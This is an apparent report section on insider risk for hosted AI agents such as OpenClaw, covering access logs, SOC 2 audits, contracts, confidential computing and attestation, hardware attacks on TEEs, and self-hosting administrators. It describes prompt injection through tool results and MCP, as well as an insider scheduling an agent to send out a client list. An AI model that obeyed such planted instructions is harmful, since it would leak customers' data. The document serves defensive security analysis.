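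These threats work best on people who want to keep their jobs. They may do less to deter someone who has just been dismissed, like Muneeb Akhter, or someone offered a bribe worth more than a year's pay. For those people, the host has to rely on prevention, starting with closing their accounts before telling them they are leaving.

### Logs kept by the party under suspicion

The firm's main difficulty with a provider's log is that the provider keeps it. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) starts from the problem that whoever runs a log may benefit from leaving an entry out or removing it later. A provider that wants to avoid embarrassment has that incentive even if only one employee did anything wrong.

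Providers can at least deny staff access to the logs of their own activity. GitLab staff reach production databases and consoles through a system called Teleport. GitLab keeps Teleport's logs for a year, forbids anyone to change them during that time, and limits who can read them. This helps against a support engineer acting alone, but the customer still has to trust whoever runs the log and the provider as a whole.

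A signed, append-only log makes later changes detectable. Software calculates a short fingerprint of each entry, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this until one fingerprint represents the whole log. The customer saves this final fingerprint. To prove that an entry is in the log, the provider supplies the few fingerprints needed to recalculate the final fingerprint, about 20 for a log of a million entries. A second proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order. If the provider has deleted an entry since the customer saved the fingerprint, this proof fails.

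Anthropic offers a log of this kind in beta for its access records, and customers can check the proofs on their own computers. But the proofs can't reveal access that was never logged. Anthropic says that all its internal tools that can reach the covered content record each view, so the log is complete only if employees can't reach that content without those tools. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* distinguishes checking the log's keeper from checking that the entries are safe to rely on. A customer who checks only the keeper can miss misuse that the log has recorded.

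GitLab lets support staff copy even its most sensitive class of customer data to their company laptops for an active case. They have to document the copy in the ticket and delete the data when the case closes. An access log might show the engineer opening the file, but the customer depends on the engineer's notes and GitLab's monitoring of the laptop to know what happens to the copy.

Evidence from outside the provider is therefore useful, and the firm can gather it by planting canary tokens or by holding its own encryption key and logging each use. Anthropic cautions that its systems keep such keys in memory for short periods, so the firm's key log may not show a separate entry when an employee reads its data. The firm could still ask about any unexplained use of the key that the log does record.

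### What a SOC 2 report covers

Providers often answer questions about staff access with a SOC 2 report. SOC 2 is an American accounting standard for examining a service company's controls. In a Type 1 report, an independent auditor gives an opinion on the design of the controls at one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six months or a year. OpenAI has a Type 2 report for the infrastructure behind its API and business products.

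The company describes its own system and controls, and the auditor tests them, largely by sampling. If the host requires a manager to approve every login to a customer's machine, the auditor might check 25 of the year's 400 logins for approvals. If an engineer misused one of the 400, the sample would have a one in sixteen chance of including it, and even then the auditor would probably find a valid ticket and a manager's approval.

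The report is still useful because it shows whether the host follows its procedure at all, and auditors must list the failures they find. It may also be the only outside check on access that bypasses the customer. Microsoft, for example, cites SOC 2 audits for its emergency access on Azure. The firm should read the full report. Companies often share it only under a confidentiality agreement, as GitLab's *Security* says GitLab does. A host's report may cover its website and billing but leave out the agent machines, and it often excludes the cloud company's controls.

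### What a contract gives after the harm

A contract can give the firm a right to notice, a right to leave and a claim for compensation if an engineer reads its mail, but it can't stop the engineer from reading it. Under EU data protection law, a host that handles personal data for a business must also report a breach to that business without undue delay, which it can do only once it knows about the breach.

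To claim compensation, the firm would usually have to prove that someone at the host broke the contract and that this caused a loss. Most of the evidence would be in the host's logs. Many software contracts also cap damages at the fees paid in the previous twelve months, or $660 for a firm that pays $55 a month. That might not cover an hour or two of a lawyer's time, let alone the cost of telling every client that someone at the host has seen their tax returns.

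Larger customers negotiate higher liability caps for breaches of confidentiality, notice of every staff access, and a right to copies of the logs. The accountancy firm probably has to accept a host's standard terms, but it can compare different hosts' terms before it buys. It should look for a rule on when staff may read customer content, a deadline for reporting misuse, and a promise to keep access logs long enough for an investigation. Logs kept for only 30 days may be gone by the time a client complains.

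## Encrypted execution and remote attestation

Approval rules, logs and contracts restrain employees who can read a customer's agent. Confidential computing is meant to remove that ability, even from administrators who fully control the hypervisor. Remote attestation lets the customer check which code the machine is running before sending it any secrets.

### From start-up to key release

Many Intel and AMD server processors support confidential computing through trusted execution environments (TEEs). Intel's SGX protects a selected part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, known as a confidential virtual machine. Confidential virtual machines suit agents better because OpenClaw can run in one without being rewritten.

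Suppose the accountancy firm's host uses SEV-SNP. When the agent machine starts, the hypervisor loads its initial software into memory, and a security processor on the chip calculates a fingerprint of that software, called its measurement. The chip also creates an encryption key for the machine, which never leaves the chip. It encrypts the machine's private data before writing it to memory and decrypts it only inside the chip.

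The first pieces of software then measure whatever they load next, such as the operating system and the agent program. To get one value for the whole sequence, they repeat a short calculation, in which H is the fingerprint function:

new value = H(old value, H(next component))

If someone changes, omits or reorders a component, the final value is different.

The firm's own computer now requests evidence by sending the agent machine a random number. The agent machine creates a public and private key pair, then requests a report from the security processor. The report contains the first measurement, the chip's firmware version, the random number and a fingerprint of the public key. The security processor signs the report with a key that AMD's certificates confirm as genuine, and the agent machine sends it to the firm with the later measurements. The random number shows that the report is new.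 The fingerprint ties the public key to the measured machine, so an eavesdropper can't substitute another key.

The firm's computer checks the signature, the random number and the firmware version, and compares the measurements with the values it expects. If every check passes, it encrypts the disk key and the bank token with the machine's public key and sends them. If a host engineer had added a remote login to the operating system, the measurements would differ and the firm's computer would withhold both. The machine would still run, but neither it nor the engineer could decrypt the disk.

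An administrator who copies the running agent's memory through the hypervisor gets ciphertext. This fixes the main weakness of customer-held disk keys, which an ordinary virtual machine has to keep readable in memory. Methods that compute directly on encrypted data would remove the need to trust the processor, but Forough and colleagues put the slowdown at 100 to 10,000 times, so an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take between 17 minutes and 28 hours.

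#### Graphics processors

Large language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. If only the main processor is protected, the prompt becomes readable when it reaches the GPU. Nvidia's H100 and later chips have a confidential mode that protects the GPU's memory and encrypts its traffic with the main processor. The GPU produces its own attestation report, which the customer or the confidential virtual machine has to check as well. Forough and colleagues cite tests in which this mode reduced GPU throughput by only 4 to 8%.

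The accountancy firm's agent uses an outside model, so the GPU belongs to the model service. The firm would need one attestation from the agent machine and another from the model service. If only the agent machine is confidential, the model service's staff may still be able to read every prompt.

### Which parts of an agent are covered

Forough and colleagues reviewed confidential computing for agents in 2026 and found the best evidence for single calls to a model. There is much less for the memory, tools and cooperation between agents that distinguish an agent from a chatbot. Applied to the accountancy firm, their analysis looks roughly like this:

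| Part of the firm's agent | Protection from the operator's staff |
|---|---|
| Program and working memory | Covered on a confidential agent machine |
| Credentials in use | Covered on a confidential agent machine |
| Model call | Covered only if the model service is attested too |
| Files on disk | Contents covered if the key is released after attestation; staff can still delete them or restore old copies |
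| Mail, bank and chat services | Outside |
| Other companies' agents | Outside, unless the firm can attest each one |
| Time, size and destination of messages | Outside |

Long-term memory is less protected than the table suggests. Many agents keep it in a vector store, a database that finds passages by meaning, and this store often runs on a separate server. According to Forough and colleagues, none of the confidential-computing systems in use protects these stores. OpenClaw's plain text files are easier to protect because they can stay on the agent machine's encrypted disk.

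Encryption also doesn't stop staff from restoring an old copy of the disk. Suppose a bookkeeper tells the agent on Monday to stop sending reports to a former partner. On Tuesday an insider restores Sunday's copy. The copy is genuine, the software passes attestation, and the agent resumes sending the reports. To prevent this, the system needs a counter that goes up with each change and that the operator can't lower.

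An insider can learn a good deal from an agent's traffic without reading any content. If the agent contacts a bank and then sends one client six long messages in an hour, the insider may guess that the client is in trouble. Operators can also stop or slow the machine, because confidential computing does not protect availability.

The protection ends when data leaves the machine, so the mail provider's staff can still read the firm's mail. Tools also send text back to the agent, and that text can contain planted instructions. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which has no built-in way to verify a tool's identity. Forough and colleagues describe a study of 847 attack scenarios in which MCP's design made attacks with planted instructions 23 to 41% more successful than comparable connections without it. Attestation could identify the software behind a tool,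 but a genuine tool can still return a poisoned document.

An employee whom encryption keeps out of the agent's machine could still email the firm a message with hidden instructions for the agent, as any outsider could. Confidential computing removes the insider's advantage here but does not make the agent harder to deceive.

### Omega

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) describes Omega, one of the more complete attempts to run entire agents under this kind of protection. Most of the team works at the Technical University of Munich.

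The Munich team found that a confidential virtual machine took about 18 seconds to start, and AMD's design allows only about 500 of them on one server. Omega therefore puts many agents in one confidential virtual machine instead of giving each its own, and separates them with privilege levels, a feature of AMD's processors. A small monitor has the most privileges and measures the rest of the system at start-up. Below it, a management layer handles storage, the GPU and communication. The agents and the language model run at the lowest level and can't read the management layer's memory.

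Agents in Omega have no direct access to the network. When an agent wants to use a tool or contact another agent, the management layer checks the request against a written policy and blocks anything the policy doesn't allow. The accountancy firm could, for example, permit mail only to addresses on its client list. Omega also keeps a log of actions that shows if it has been altered, and it stores long-term memory with a counter that shows if an older copy has replaced the current one.

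#### Threat model and attestation

Bodea and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the hypervisor, the server's operating system, the network and the storage. That covers nearly everything a cloud administrator can do remotely. They treat models, tools and other agents as untrusted until Omega has measured them, and then assume they behave as measured. They exclude physical attacks, denial of service and side channels (leaks through signals such as timing).

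Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds. Omega can reuse many of these results, so later requests need only about 0.2 seconds for the input and output. A proof produced with a program called Tamarin shows that a customer who accepts the final report has a result from a genuine Omega system, provided the processor and GPU reports are trustworthy.

#### Tests and overhead

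The test server had two 96-core AMD processors and one Nvidia H100. The agents used a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters to carry out tasks from WebArena, a collection of practice websites for jobs such as tracking orders and updating accounts. The tests excluded two of the sites because of technical problems. They compared Omega with agents in containers, ordinary virtual machines and separate confidential virtual machines.

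| Comparison | Omega's result |
|---|---|
| Time per step, against containers | 36% longer |
| Time per step, against ordinary virtual machines | 7% longer |
| Time per step, against separate confidential virtual machines | 5 to 20% shorter |
| Memory for many agents, against separate confidential virtual machines | About one tenth |

The paper's introduction describes this as matching the performance of unprotected systems. That is fair for ordinary virtual machines but not for containers. The timings also exclude the time spent calculating measurements.

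The prototype did not implement the separation by privilege level, and the team tested it without measured boot. The team estimated from the number of switches between levels that the separation would add no more than 0.03% to the running time. That estimate is plausible, but the tests measured only the speed of an unfinished system, so they couldn't show whether the separation would be secure.

The policies cut the share of planted-instruction attacks that led the agent to make a harmful tool call from about 98% to zero. But the team had written a policy for each type of attack, and one type failed only if the user refused to confirm the action. Attacks also still confused the agent when the policies were on. The best model chose the correct tool call 99% of the time normally, 71% with planted instructions, and 81% with both planted instructions and the policies.

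For the accountancy firm, these delays are small. An agent that runs all day seldom has to start, so 18 seconds at startup hardly matters. A step that takes ten seconds on an ordinary virtual machine would take 10.7. A host could give the firm its own confidential virtual machine today, without waiting for Omega. The harder part is deciding what the machine should run and who checks it.

### Services already in use

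Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone. The servers use Apple's own chips, and Apple left out remote logins and general-purpose logging. A phone encrypts each request so that only servers running software listed in a public log can read it. Apple promised to publish the software images for inspection. In October 2024 it released tools for running the software on a Mac and offered rewards of up to $1 million for finding serious flaws.

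Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models in a protected environment on its own AI chips. NCC Group, the consultancy that reviewed AWS's Nitro design, examined the system for several months and found three faults in the attestation software. It also found that, under certain conditions, timing could reveal who had sent a request through the relay that hides users' IP addresses. Google rated the timing risk as low and said it was working on fixes. NCC concluded that the design tightly limited the exposure of users' data unless Google as an organisation decided otherwise. The system should therefore protect users much better against a rogue engineer than against a decision by Google's management.

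Apple and Google built these services for features of their own products, and both services discard each request after answering it. But the accountancy firm's agent has to keep its memory and credentials overnight. A similar service could protect the agent's model calls, as AWS intends with the Mantle engine, but the machine running the agent would still need its own protection.

Tools for attested agent machines exist. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes Phala Network's dstack, which puts ordinary containers into Intel TDX machines with few code changes. A host could use it for OpenClaw. However, Forough and colleagues found no widely established system that protects a working agent from end to end. They also cite a survey of more than 600 IT leaders in which 75% said their organisations were adopting confidential computing, but only 18% had it in production.

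### "Not even the provider can see your data"

Providers of confidential computing often make a promise like this. It holds only if the hardware works, the measured code is harmless, someone competent has inspected that code, and the customer verifies the attestation.

#### The hardware is sound

Researchers broke AMD's protection several times in 2026 without tampering with the memory chips. Tom's Hardware reported on Fabricked, an attack that let a malicious cloud host read confidential machines and forge their attestation reports. In November, The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) described two more attacks.

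In the Mior attack, a team at ETH Zurich read and changed a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. The team also made a malicious machine produce a harmless machine's attestation report. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the server's start-up firmware, plus a device such as a graphics card. XCA's *Mior* (2026), the team's own page, classes the attack as software-only. The team tested one recent processor and thinks two older generations may be vulnerable.

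Skyfall, by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, recovered a disk-encryption key from a protected test machine. The researchers had altered the machine to pause at the right moment, but they say a real attacker could get the same result another way.

A cloud company's engineers may well control both the hypervisor and the firmware, so these attacks come from the people SEV-SNP is supposed to keep out. AMD accepted them as flaws, listed a first set of fixes dated August 12, and planned to send server makers further updates in November and December. Customers depend on the operator to install these fixes.

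The attestation report includes the firmware version, so the firm's computer can refuse a machine that lacks the fixes. This safeguard can also fail. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) describes how researchers extracted the secret that an older AMD processor, EPYC Milan, uses to derive its signing keys. Someone with that secret could sign a report for any firmware version, including one that the machine doesn't run.

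The protection still has some value despite these flaws. Mior requires altered firmware and rare skills, which would probably stop a curious employee but perhaps not a government that recruits insiders.

#### The measured code is harmless

Attestation verifies which code a machine is running, but not whether that code is secure. If the approved image contains an SSH server and the host's key, the measurement will match and the host's engineers can log in. They could then read the transcripts, even though the cloud company's staff would see only ciphertext. A machine running the vulnerable version of SGLang that let an intruder into NEAR AI would also attest correctly, and the intruder could attack it from inside the encrypted area.

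KiloClaw's control plane sends new settings to customers' machines. If a confidential version of the service accepted them, an employee could change the agent's behaviour without altering any measured code. To prevent this, the image would have to reject outside settings unless the customer had signed them.

An agent's instructions and skills also change during normal use, so attestation has no fixed value to compare them with. A measurement taken at start-up can show that OpenClaw is genuine, but not that the line forbidding the release of client documents is still in its instruction file. The firm would have to keep its own fingerprint of that file and update it after every approved change.

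#### Someone has inspected it

If the firm gets the expected measurement it checks against from the host, a successful check shows only that the host is running what it says it is running. That still helps against an engineer who secretly changes one customer's machine, but not against a harmful image that the host gives every customer.

An outside reviewer has to rebuild the image from its source code and get the same measurement, as with a public log of releases. Every update needs a new review, so the firm may have to run an urgent security fix before anyone outside has examined it. An insider can therefore still introduce new code through an update under confidential computing, though doing so visibly changes the measurement.

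Apple and Google can attract reviewers because millions of people use their services. A small agent host would have to pay reviewers. It could reduce their work by using a standard public image for most of the machine and having them examine only the parts the host adds.

#### The customer performs the check

Apple builds the check into the phone, so users don't have to do anything. A bookkeeper who opens a hosted agent in a web browser has no built-in check. A "verified" badge on the page wouldn't prove that the machine is protected, because a dishonest employee who can edit the page could show the same badge for an unprotected one.

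Attestation works best as a condition for releasing the disk key. A small program on the firm's own computer, or at an independent company, could hold the key and send it only after attestation succeeds. The agent wouldn't start without the key, so nobody would have to remember to check the attestation report. If the host runs that program, its staff can change the expected measurement or release the key themselves.

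SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the usual encryption for internet connections. In the attack, the customer verifies a genuine server, but the attacker diverts the connection to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected products included Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Contrast, a tool from Edgeless Systems for running containers confidentially. This matters for key release because the accountancy firm could approve the right machine but send its bank token to the compromised one.

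### Staff with physical access

Since 2025, four attacks have shown that data-centre technicians' access to the hardware is still a risk when memory is encrypted. Each attack uses a small device fitted inside the server.

| Attack | Year | What the researchers showed | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | 2025 | Secrets read from Intel SGX on servers with older DDR4 memory, including attestation keys | Up to about $1,000 |
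| Battering RAM | 2025 | Protected SGX memory read and changed; AMD's fixes for an earlier attack bypassed; DDR4 only | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | Attestation keys taken from up-to-date Intel machines; signing keys taken from AMD machines; newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop | 2026 | Protected memory read and attestation forged on Intel TDX; write protection broken on Intel and AMD; DDR5 | $159 in parts |

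The prices come from the researchers and from Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), which put the first two attacks at between $50 and $1,000. KU Leuven, where part of the Battering RAM team works, gave the $50 figure for that device. Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for equipment of this kind, which would have been too expensive for most technicians. The new figures leave out the researchers' time, but a later attacker needs less time because the DDRop and Battering RAM teams have published their designs.

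TEE.fail has the widest consequences because the attack steals attestation keys. With a key from one genuine Intel machine, the team could sign reports for software running with no protection. It also passed off an Nvidia GPU report from a different computer as its own. An attacker could therefore buy a server and extract its key at home, without entering the data centre. A dishonest employee of the accountancy firm's host could then use the control plane to start the agent on that server, and the firm's computer would send it the keys.

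The DDRop attack, which researchers disclosed in September 2026, works at the normal speed of current server memory. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) copied a protected TDX machine's memory and restored the original state, so the machine kept running with no sign of the intrusion. They showed this only in TDX's default mode, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), but the stronger optional mode still allowed a forged attestation report. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, administrators and contractors among the likely attackers, along with people who tamper with hardware during delivery and authorities who compel access.

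DDRop requires control of the server's hypervisor or operating system as well as physical access, and Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a similar condition for TEE.fail. If an operator strictly separates administrator rights from physical access, a technician and an administrator would have to collude, which provides much of the benefit of a second approver. A small provider whose two engineers both manage the software and visit the data centre gets none of that benefit. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that their device takes minutes to install and the rest happens in software, so the visit can be short.

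#### The manufacturers' position

Intel and AMD say they never promised to stop such attacks. Intel (2025) considered WireTap and Battering RAM outside the scope of its memory encryption and didn't plan to list them as official vulnerabilities. It kept that position in its *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD plans no fix, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Arm also excludes physical attacks, according to The Hacker News (2025).

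The companies could do little for existing processors anyway. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption with an update, so a full fix requires new chips. Intel does recommend an optional integrity mode that gives some protection against Battering RAM. In December 2025, AMD issued updates for a different physical attack, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, even though it considered that attack out of scope too.

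The exclusion is reasonable as engineering because protecting against someone who holds the hardware is expensive, but it conflicts with how companies sell the technology. A buyer told that not even the provider can see the data will assume that the provider's technicians can't either. The poster by Chuang and colleagues advises users to make sure they trust their cloud, though many had hoped the technology would make that trust unnecessary.

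### Guarded sites, inventories and hidden routing

Operators can respond by controlling physical access to the servers. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes that organisations vouch for their own machines, notes that large providers' data centres are better protected physically. Cameras, locked racks and escorted visits keep strangers out and make a technician's visit harder to hide. For Private Cloud Compute, Apple also inspects the servers' parts during manufacture and fits a switch that detects when a server is opened. But the operator hires the guards and technicians, so the accountancy firm again relies on the operator to supervise its own staff.

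A hardware inventory protects against attacks that use a server in the attacker's home. The operator lists the individual processors in its guarded buildings, and the customer's computer releases keys only to those processors. A key stolen from any other processor cannot be used to obtain the customer's keys. Intel says platform owners can show which machines they control by identifying the machines' certificates during attestation. According to Chuang and colleagues, several blockchain projects are introducing such lists or other checks on a machine's location.

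An inventory of processors doesn't protect against tampering with a listed server. An employee who could add processors to the inventory without approval could also add their own. The firm would be safer if an outside auditor visited the site before signing each change.

Apple also hides whose request a server is handling. An independent company relays the request so that Apple doesn't see the phone's network address, and the system that chooses a server doesn't receive the user's identity. An insider who has tampered with one server therefore can't direct a particular person's requests to it and has to wait for them to arrive by chance.

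That chance is small for a person who asks a few questions a day, but an agent makes many more calls. Suppose the accountancy firm's agent makes 500 model calls a day, spread at random over 1,000 servers, and an insider has tampered with one server. The chance that at least one call reaches that server in a day is 1 − (999/1,000)^500, or about 39%. Over five working days it is about 92%. A single call can contain the agent's standing instructions and several clients' messages, and the text itself will often reveal which firm sent it.

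Hidden routing also works only for model calls, because any server can answer them. The agent machine holds one customer's memory and credentials, and the control plane needs its location to start it, update it and route users to it. An insider targeting the accountancy firm's agent can therefore look up its server and tell an accomplice in the data centre which rack to open.

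## Insiders in self-hosted deployments

Self-hosting usually replaces some operators with others without eliminating them. If the accountancy firm runs the agent itself, no hosting company's employee can look up its server or log in to it. But someone still has to administer the machine, and the agent usually depends on a model service and on software written by strangers, and often on a cloud company.

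### Who remains

A hobbyist who runs OpenClaw on an old laptop at home comes closest to having no operator, because the hobbyist owns the hardware and is its only administrator. But the agent probably uses an outside model, so the model service receives the chat history. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports that OpenClaw includes this history with each message. The laptop also runs code by people the hobbyist has never met, including the developers of OpenClaw and any add-ons.

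The accountancy firm is more likely to rent a virtual machine. With 40 employees, it may have no full-time administrator, so the job falls to a bookkeeper who is good with computers or an outside IT contractor who already manages the firm's laptops and backups. Either would have full rights on the agent machine. Some of the cloud company's staff can probably reach the machine too, unless the company uses a design like AWS's Nitro. If the firm replaces the hosting company with a contractor, it has as many outside operators as before.

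A bank with its own data centre can run an open model on its own graphics processors, so it needs neither a cloud company nor a model service. But it employs separate teams for servers, storage, networks and backups, and may bring in contractors for some of that work. To the department that uses the agent, these people are in much the same position as a hosting company's engineers. The bank can apply the same measures to them, such as approvals, time limits and confidential computing, and it has enough staff for a second approver to be a meaningful check.

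| Who can reach the agent or its data | Hobbyist at home | Accountancy firm, rented server | Bank, own data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own administrators | The hobbyist | One employee, perhaps part-time | Several teams |
| Outside IT contractor | Rarely | Often, with full rights | Sometimes, with limited rights |
| Provider of the server | None | Cloud company | None |
| Model service | Receives prompts | Receives prompts | None, if the model is local |
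| Authors of updates and add-ons | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the bank can review the code first |

### In-house administrators and provider employees

An administrator at the accountancy firm knows which client is getting divorced and where the partners keep the salary list. A cloud engineer who opened the same disk would find thousands of files from a company they had probably never heard of. The administrator may also hold a grudge over a refused pay rise, or know one of the clients socially.

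A provider's employee usually has no reason to target any particular customer, but may be able to reach thousands of them. That makes the employee more useful than an insider at a single firm to a criminal who wants bank tokens from anyone. Some provider employees do target particular people. The Google engineer dismissed in 2010 knew the teenagers whose accounts he opened, and Saudi Arabia used Twitter employees to seek information on particular users. The more customers a provider has, the more likely one of its employees is to know one of them.

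Hosted and self-hosted deployments also differ in who keeps the records. At a large provider, an engineer's access usually leaves traces in systems that colleagues run. At a small firm, the person who can read everyone's mail often also manages the logs, backups and security alerts.

Nickolas Sharp, a senior developer at the network-equipment maker Ubiquiti, had administrator access to the company's AWS account. In December 2020 he used it to download gigabytes of company data. According to US prosecutors, he also set some logs to be kept for only one day. He then joined the team investigating the theft while anonymously demanding 50 bitcoin (about $2 million) from his employer. A brief internet outage at his home had exposed his real IP address during the download, and this helped investigators trace him. A judge in New York sentenced him to six years in prison in May 2023. Restrictions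 on AWS's staff could not have stopped him, because he used Ubiquiti's own account.

An administrator can also set up an attack that takes effect after they leave. Davis Lu, a developer at the power-equipment company Eaton, wrote code that would lock other users out of the network if the company disabled his account. The code ran when Eaton put him on leave in September 2019 and affected thousands of people. In August 2025, a court sentenced him to four years in prison. On an agent machine, an administrator could do much the same by writing a scheduled task in plain English for the agent to send the client list to an outside address if a certain account stops working.

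An outside IT contractor has the advantages of both kinds of insider. A technician who looks after 30 small firms may have full rights at all of them, know their owners by name and manage their logs. The contractor may be the accountancy firm's most powerful insider, and the firm may never have thought of them as an operator.

Employees who only use the agent can also become insiders if they share one gateway. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* leaves that problem out of scope, so the firm would need separate gateways to keep the payroll clerk's work from colleagues. Preferably, each gateway would run under its own operating system account or on its own machine.

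### What the studies of insiders measure

The classic research on administrators who turn against their employers comes from the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon's CERT division. Their *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) examined sabotage of computer systems in critical industries. According to the Secret Service and CERT's press release, most of the attackers were former employees who had received administrator or other privileged access when hired and were motivated at least partly by revenge. IT World Canada reported that in CERT's sabotage research, 86% of the attackers held technical jobs and 90% had administrator access.

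These percentages describe saboteurs and don't show how likely an administrator is to become one. In *Insider Threats*, Schneier pointed out that the study covered 49 attacks between 1996 and 2002 and gave no information on how common such attacks were. The study concentrated on attacks against computer systems and left out crimes such as embezzlement, in which the insider uses the system for gain. This raises the share of administrators, since wrecking a network usually takes privileged access, and makes revenge a more common motive. According to the study's summary, almost all the attackers faced criminal charges, so they are unlikely to include insiders who quietly read other people's mail.

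Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* has a much larger and more recent sample. It covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, reported by nearly a hundred contributors. People inside the affected organisation were involved in 12% of them, down from 18% a year earlier and 35% in the 2024 edition. Among 1,000 breaches in which Verizon knew the insider's role, 75% involved ordinary users and 19% system administrators. Administrators make up a small part of most workforces, so they are probably overrepresented, but the 19% includes honest mistakes such as leaving a database open to the internet.

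Deliberate misuse of access accounted for 766 breaches, or about 3.4% of the sample. In 60% of the cases with a known motive, the motive was convenience, typically an employee emailing company files to a private account to work on them at home. Financial gain was a motive in 33% and a grudge in 4%. If those cases are representative, malicious insiders caused a little over 1% of all breaches in the sample. Verizon knew the role of the person responsible in only 89 misuse breaches, and 54% of those involved ordinary users.

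Verizon attributes part of the decline in misuse to changes in who supplies its data and how well those contributors detect malicious insiders. It also calls its data a convenience sample.

The categories also make it hard to compare in-house insiders with provider insiders. Verizon counts independent contractors as internal, but hosting providers and outsourced IT support as partners. The accountancy firm's technician could therefore be either internal or a partner, depending on the contract. Verizon also counts former employees as external, whereas CERT includes them among insiders. Only CERT would therefore class Muneeb Akhter, accused of deleting databases after Opexus dismissed him, as an insider.

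Verizon lists outsiders as responsible for 100% of 7,152 breaches at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, but insider breaches may be missing from this data. Ransomware gangs, which account for many of the listed breaches, announce themselves, while quiet insiders may go unnoticed. A small firm that caught its administrator reading the partners' mail might also dismiss the person without involving anyone who supplies data to Verizon. The accountancy firm can conclude that outside criminals are the most visible danger to companies of its size, but not that its administrator is harmless.

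#### Checks a small firm can afford

With only one administrator, the firm can't copy a bank's approval system, but it can stop that person from controlling all the evidence. A partner could open a separate storage account, let the machine running the agent add log entries but not delete them, and keep the account password from the administrator. Someone with full rights on the machine could still send false entries or stop the log, though a sudden gap would at least give the partner a reason to ask what happened.

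Verizon recommends reviewing the recent activity of anyone with sensitive access who resigns or is dismissed, and reports that this check has caught many breaches. If that person administered an agent, the review should include the agent's scheduled tasks, instruction files and skills. The firm should also replace every credential the administrator could have copied.

Closing a departing administrator's account may not stop work that the agent has already started. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the security company Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw in 2026 and confirmed 24 flaws, none of them critical. One lesson was that an agent has to recheck permissions during long tasks so that a withdrawal of access takes effect at once. OpenClaw's developers have fixed the flaws that needed action, but a firm hosting its own agent gets the fixes only if someone installs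 them. A careful firm would also restart the agent on the day the administrator leaves.

### What self-administration costs

A hosting company's engineers pose an insider risk, but they also configure the network and install urgent fixes. A customer who leaves to self-host has to take over both jobs, and outside attackers can exploit mistakes in this work. The customer may therefore be accepting more risk from outsiders in order to avoid the risk from the provider's staff.

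#### Agents exposed to the internet

OpenClaw owners manage their agents through a control page. In February 2026, the security-rating company SecurityScorecard scanned the internet for these pages. *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports more than 40,000 exposed installations in the first 24 hours. The count kept rising after the first scan because so many new users were installing the program, whereas such counts normally fall as owners fix their machines.

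Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives the exact count as 40,214, at 28,663 internet addresses. Another security company, Bitsight, found more than 30,000 in scans between January 27 and February 8, according to Cruz's *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*. According to *ASTELD* (2026), reported counts had passed 500,000 by late March, and about 15,000 of those instances were directly open to known takeover methods. These scans probably used different definitions, so comparing them gives only an approximate measure of growth.

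A stranger who finds an exposed control page may still need a password to get in. SecurityScorecard's estimates of how many installations were vulnerable vary. Its own article puts the share at 35.4%, while SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) reports 63%, alongside a count of 12,812 installations open to takeover, which is only 32% of 40,214. The lower figures are safer to use, and they still mean that thousands of people had left an agent with their credentials open to strangers.

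OpenClaw's defenders dispute how much of this is the program's fault. SiliconANGLE reported that the control page accepts connections from anywhere on the internet unless the owner restricts it. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, an unofficial critique based on OpenClaw's code, replies that this describes the version packaged for Docker, a program that runs containers. The ordinary installation accepts connections only from its own computer, and the February version won't open to a network unless a password or token is set.

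The critique makes a stronger case against the owners. It found that 78% of the installations still carried one of the program's two earlier names, so they probably lacked the January 2026 security fixes. Many self-hosting owners had apparently not installed updates that a competent host would have.

According to the same critique, about 45% of the exposed installations were on Alibaba Cloud and 24.5% on DigitalOcean. Many people who administer their own agents therefore still run them on machines managed by a cloud company's staff. The scan overstates the share of self-hosted agents in the cloud because it would normally miss an agent on a laptop behind a home router.

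#### A web page that takes over a local agent

The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* describes a flaw that let a malicious web page take over an agent even if the agent was reachable only from its own computer. The attack began when the owner clicked a link containing the address of a server the attacker controlled. OpenClaw's control page, running in the owner's browser, connected to that address without checking it and sent the owner's stored access token. The malicious page then used the token to connect to the agent. A firewall that blocked incoming traffic didn't stop the attack, because the connection started in a browser on the owner's machine.

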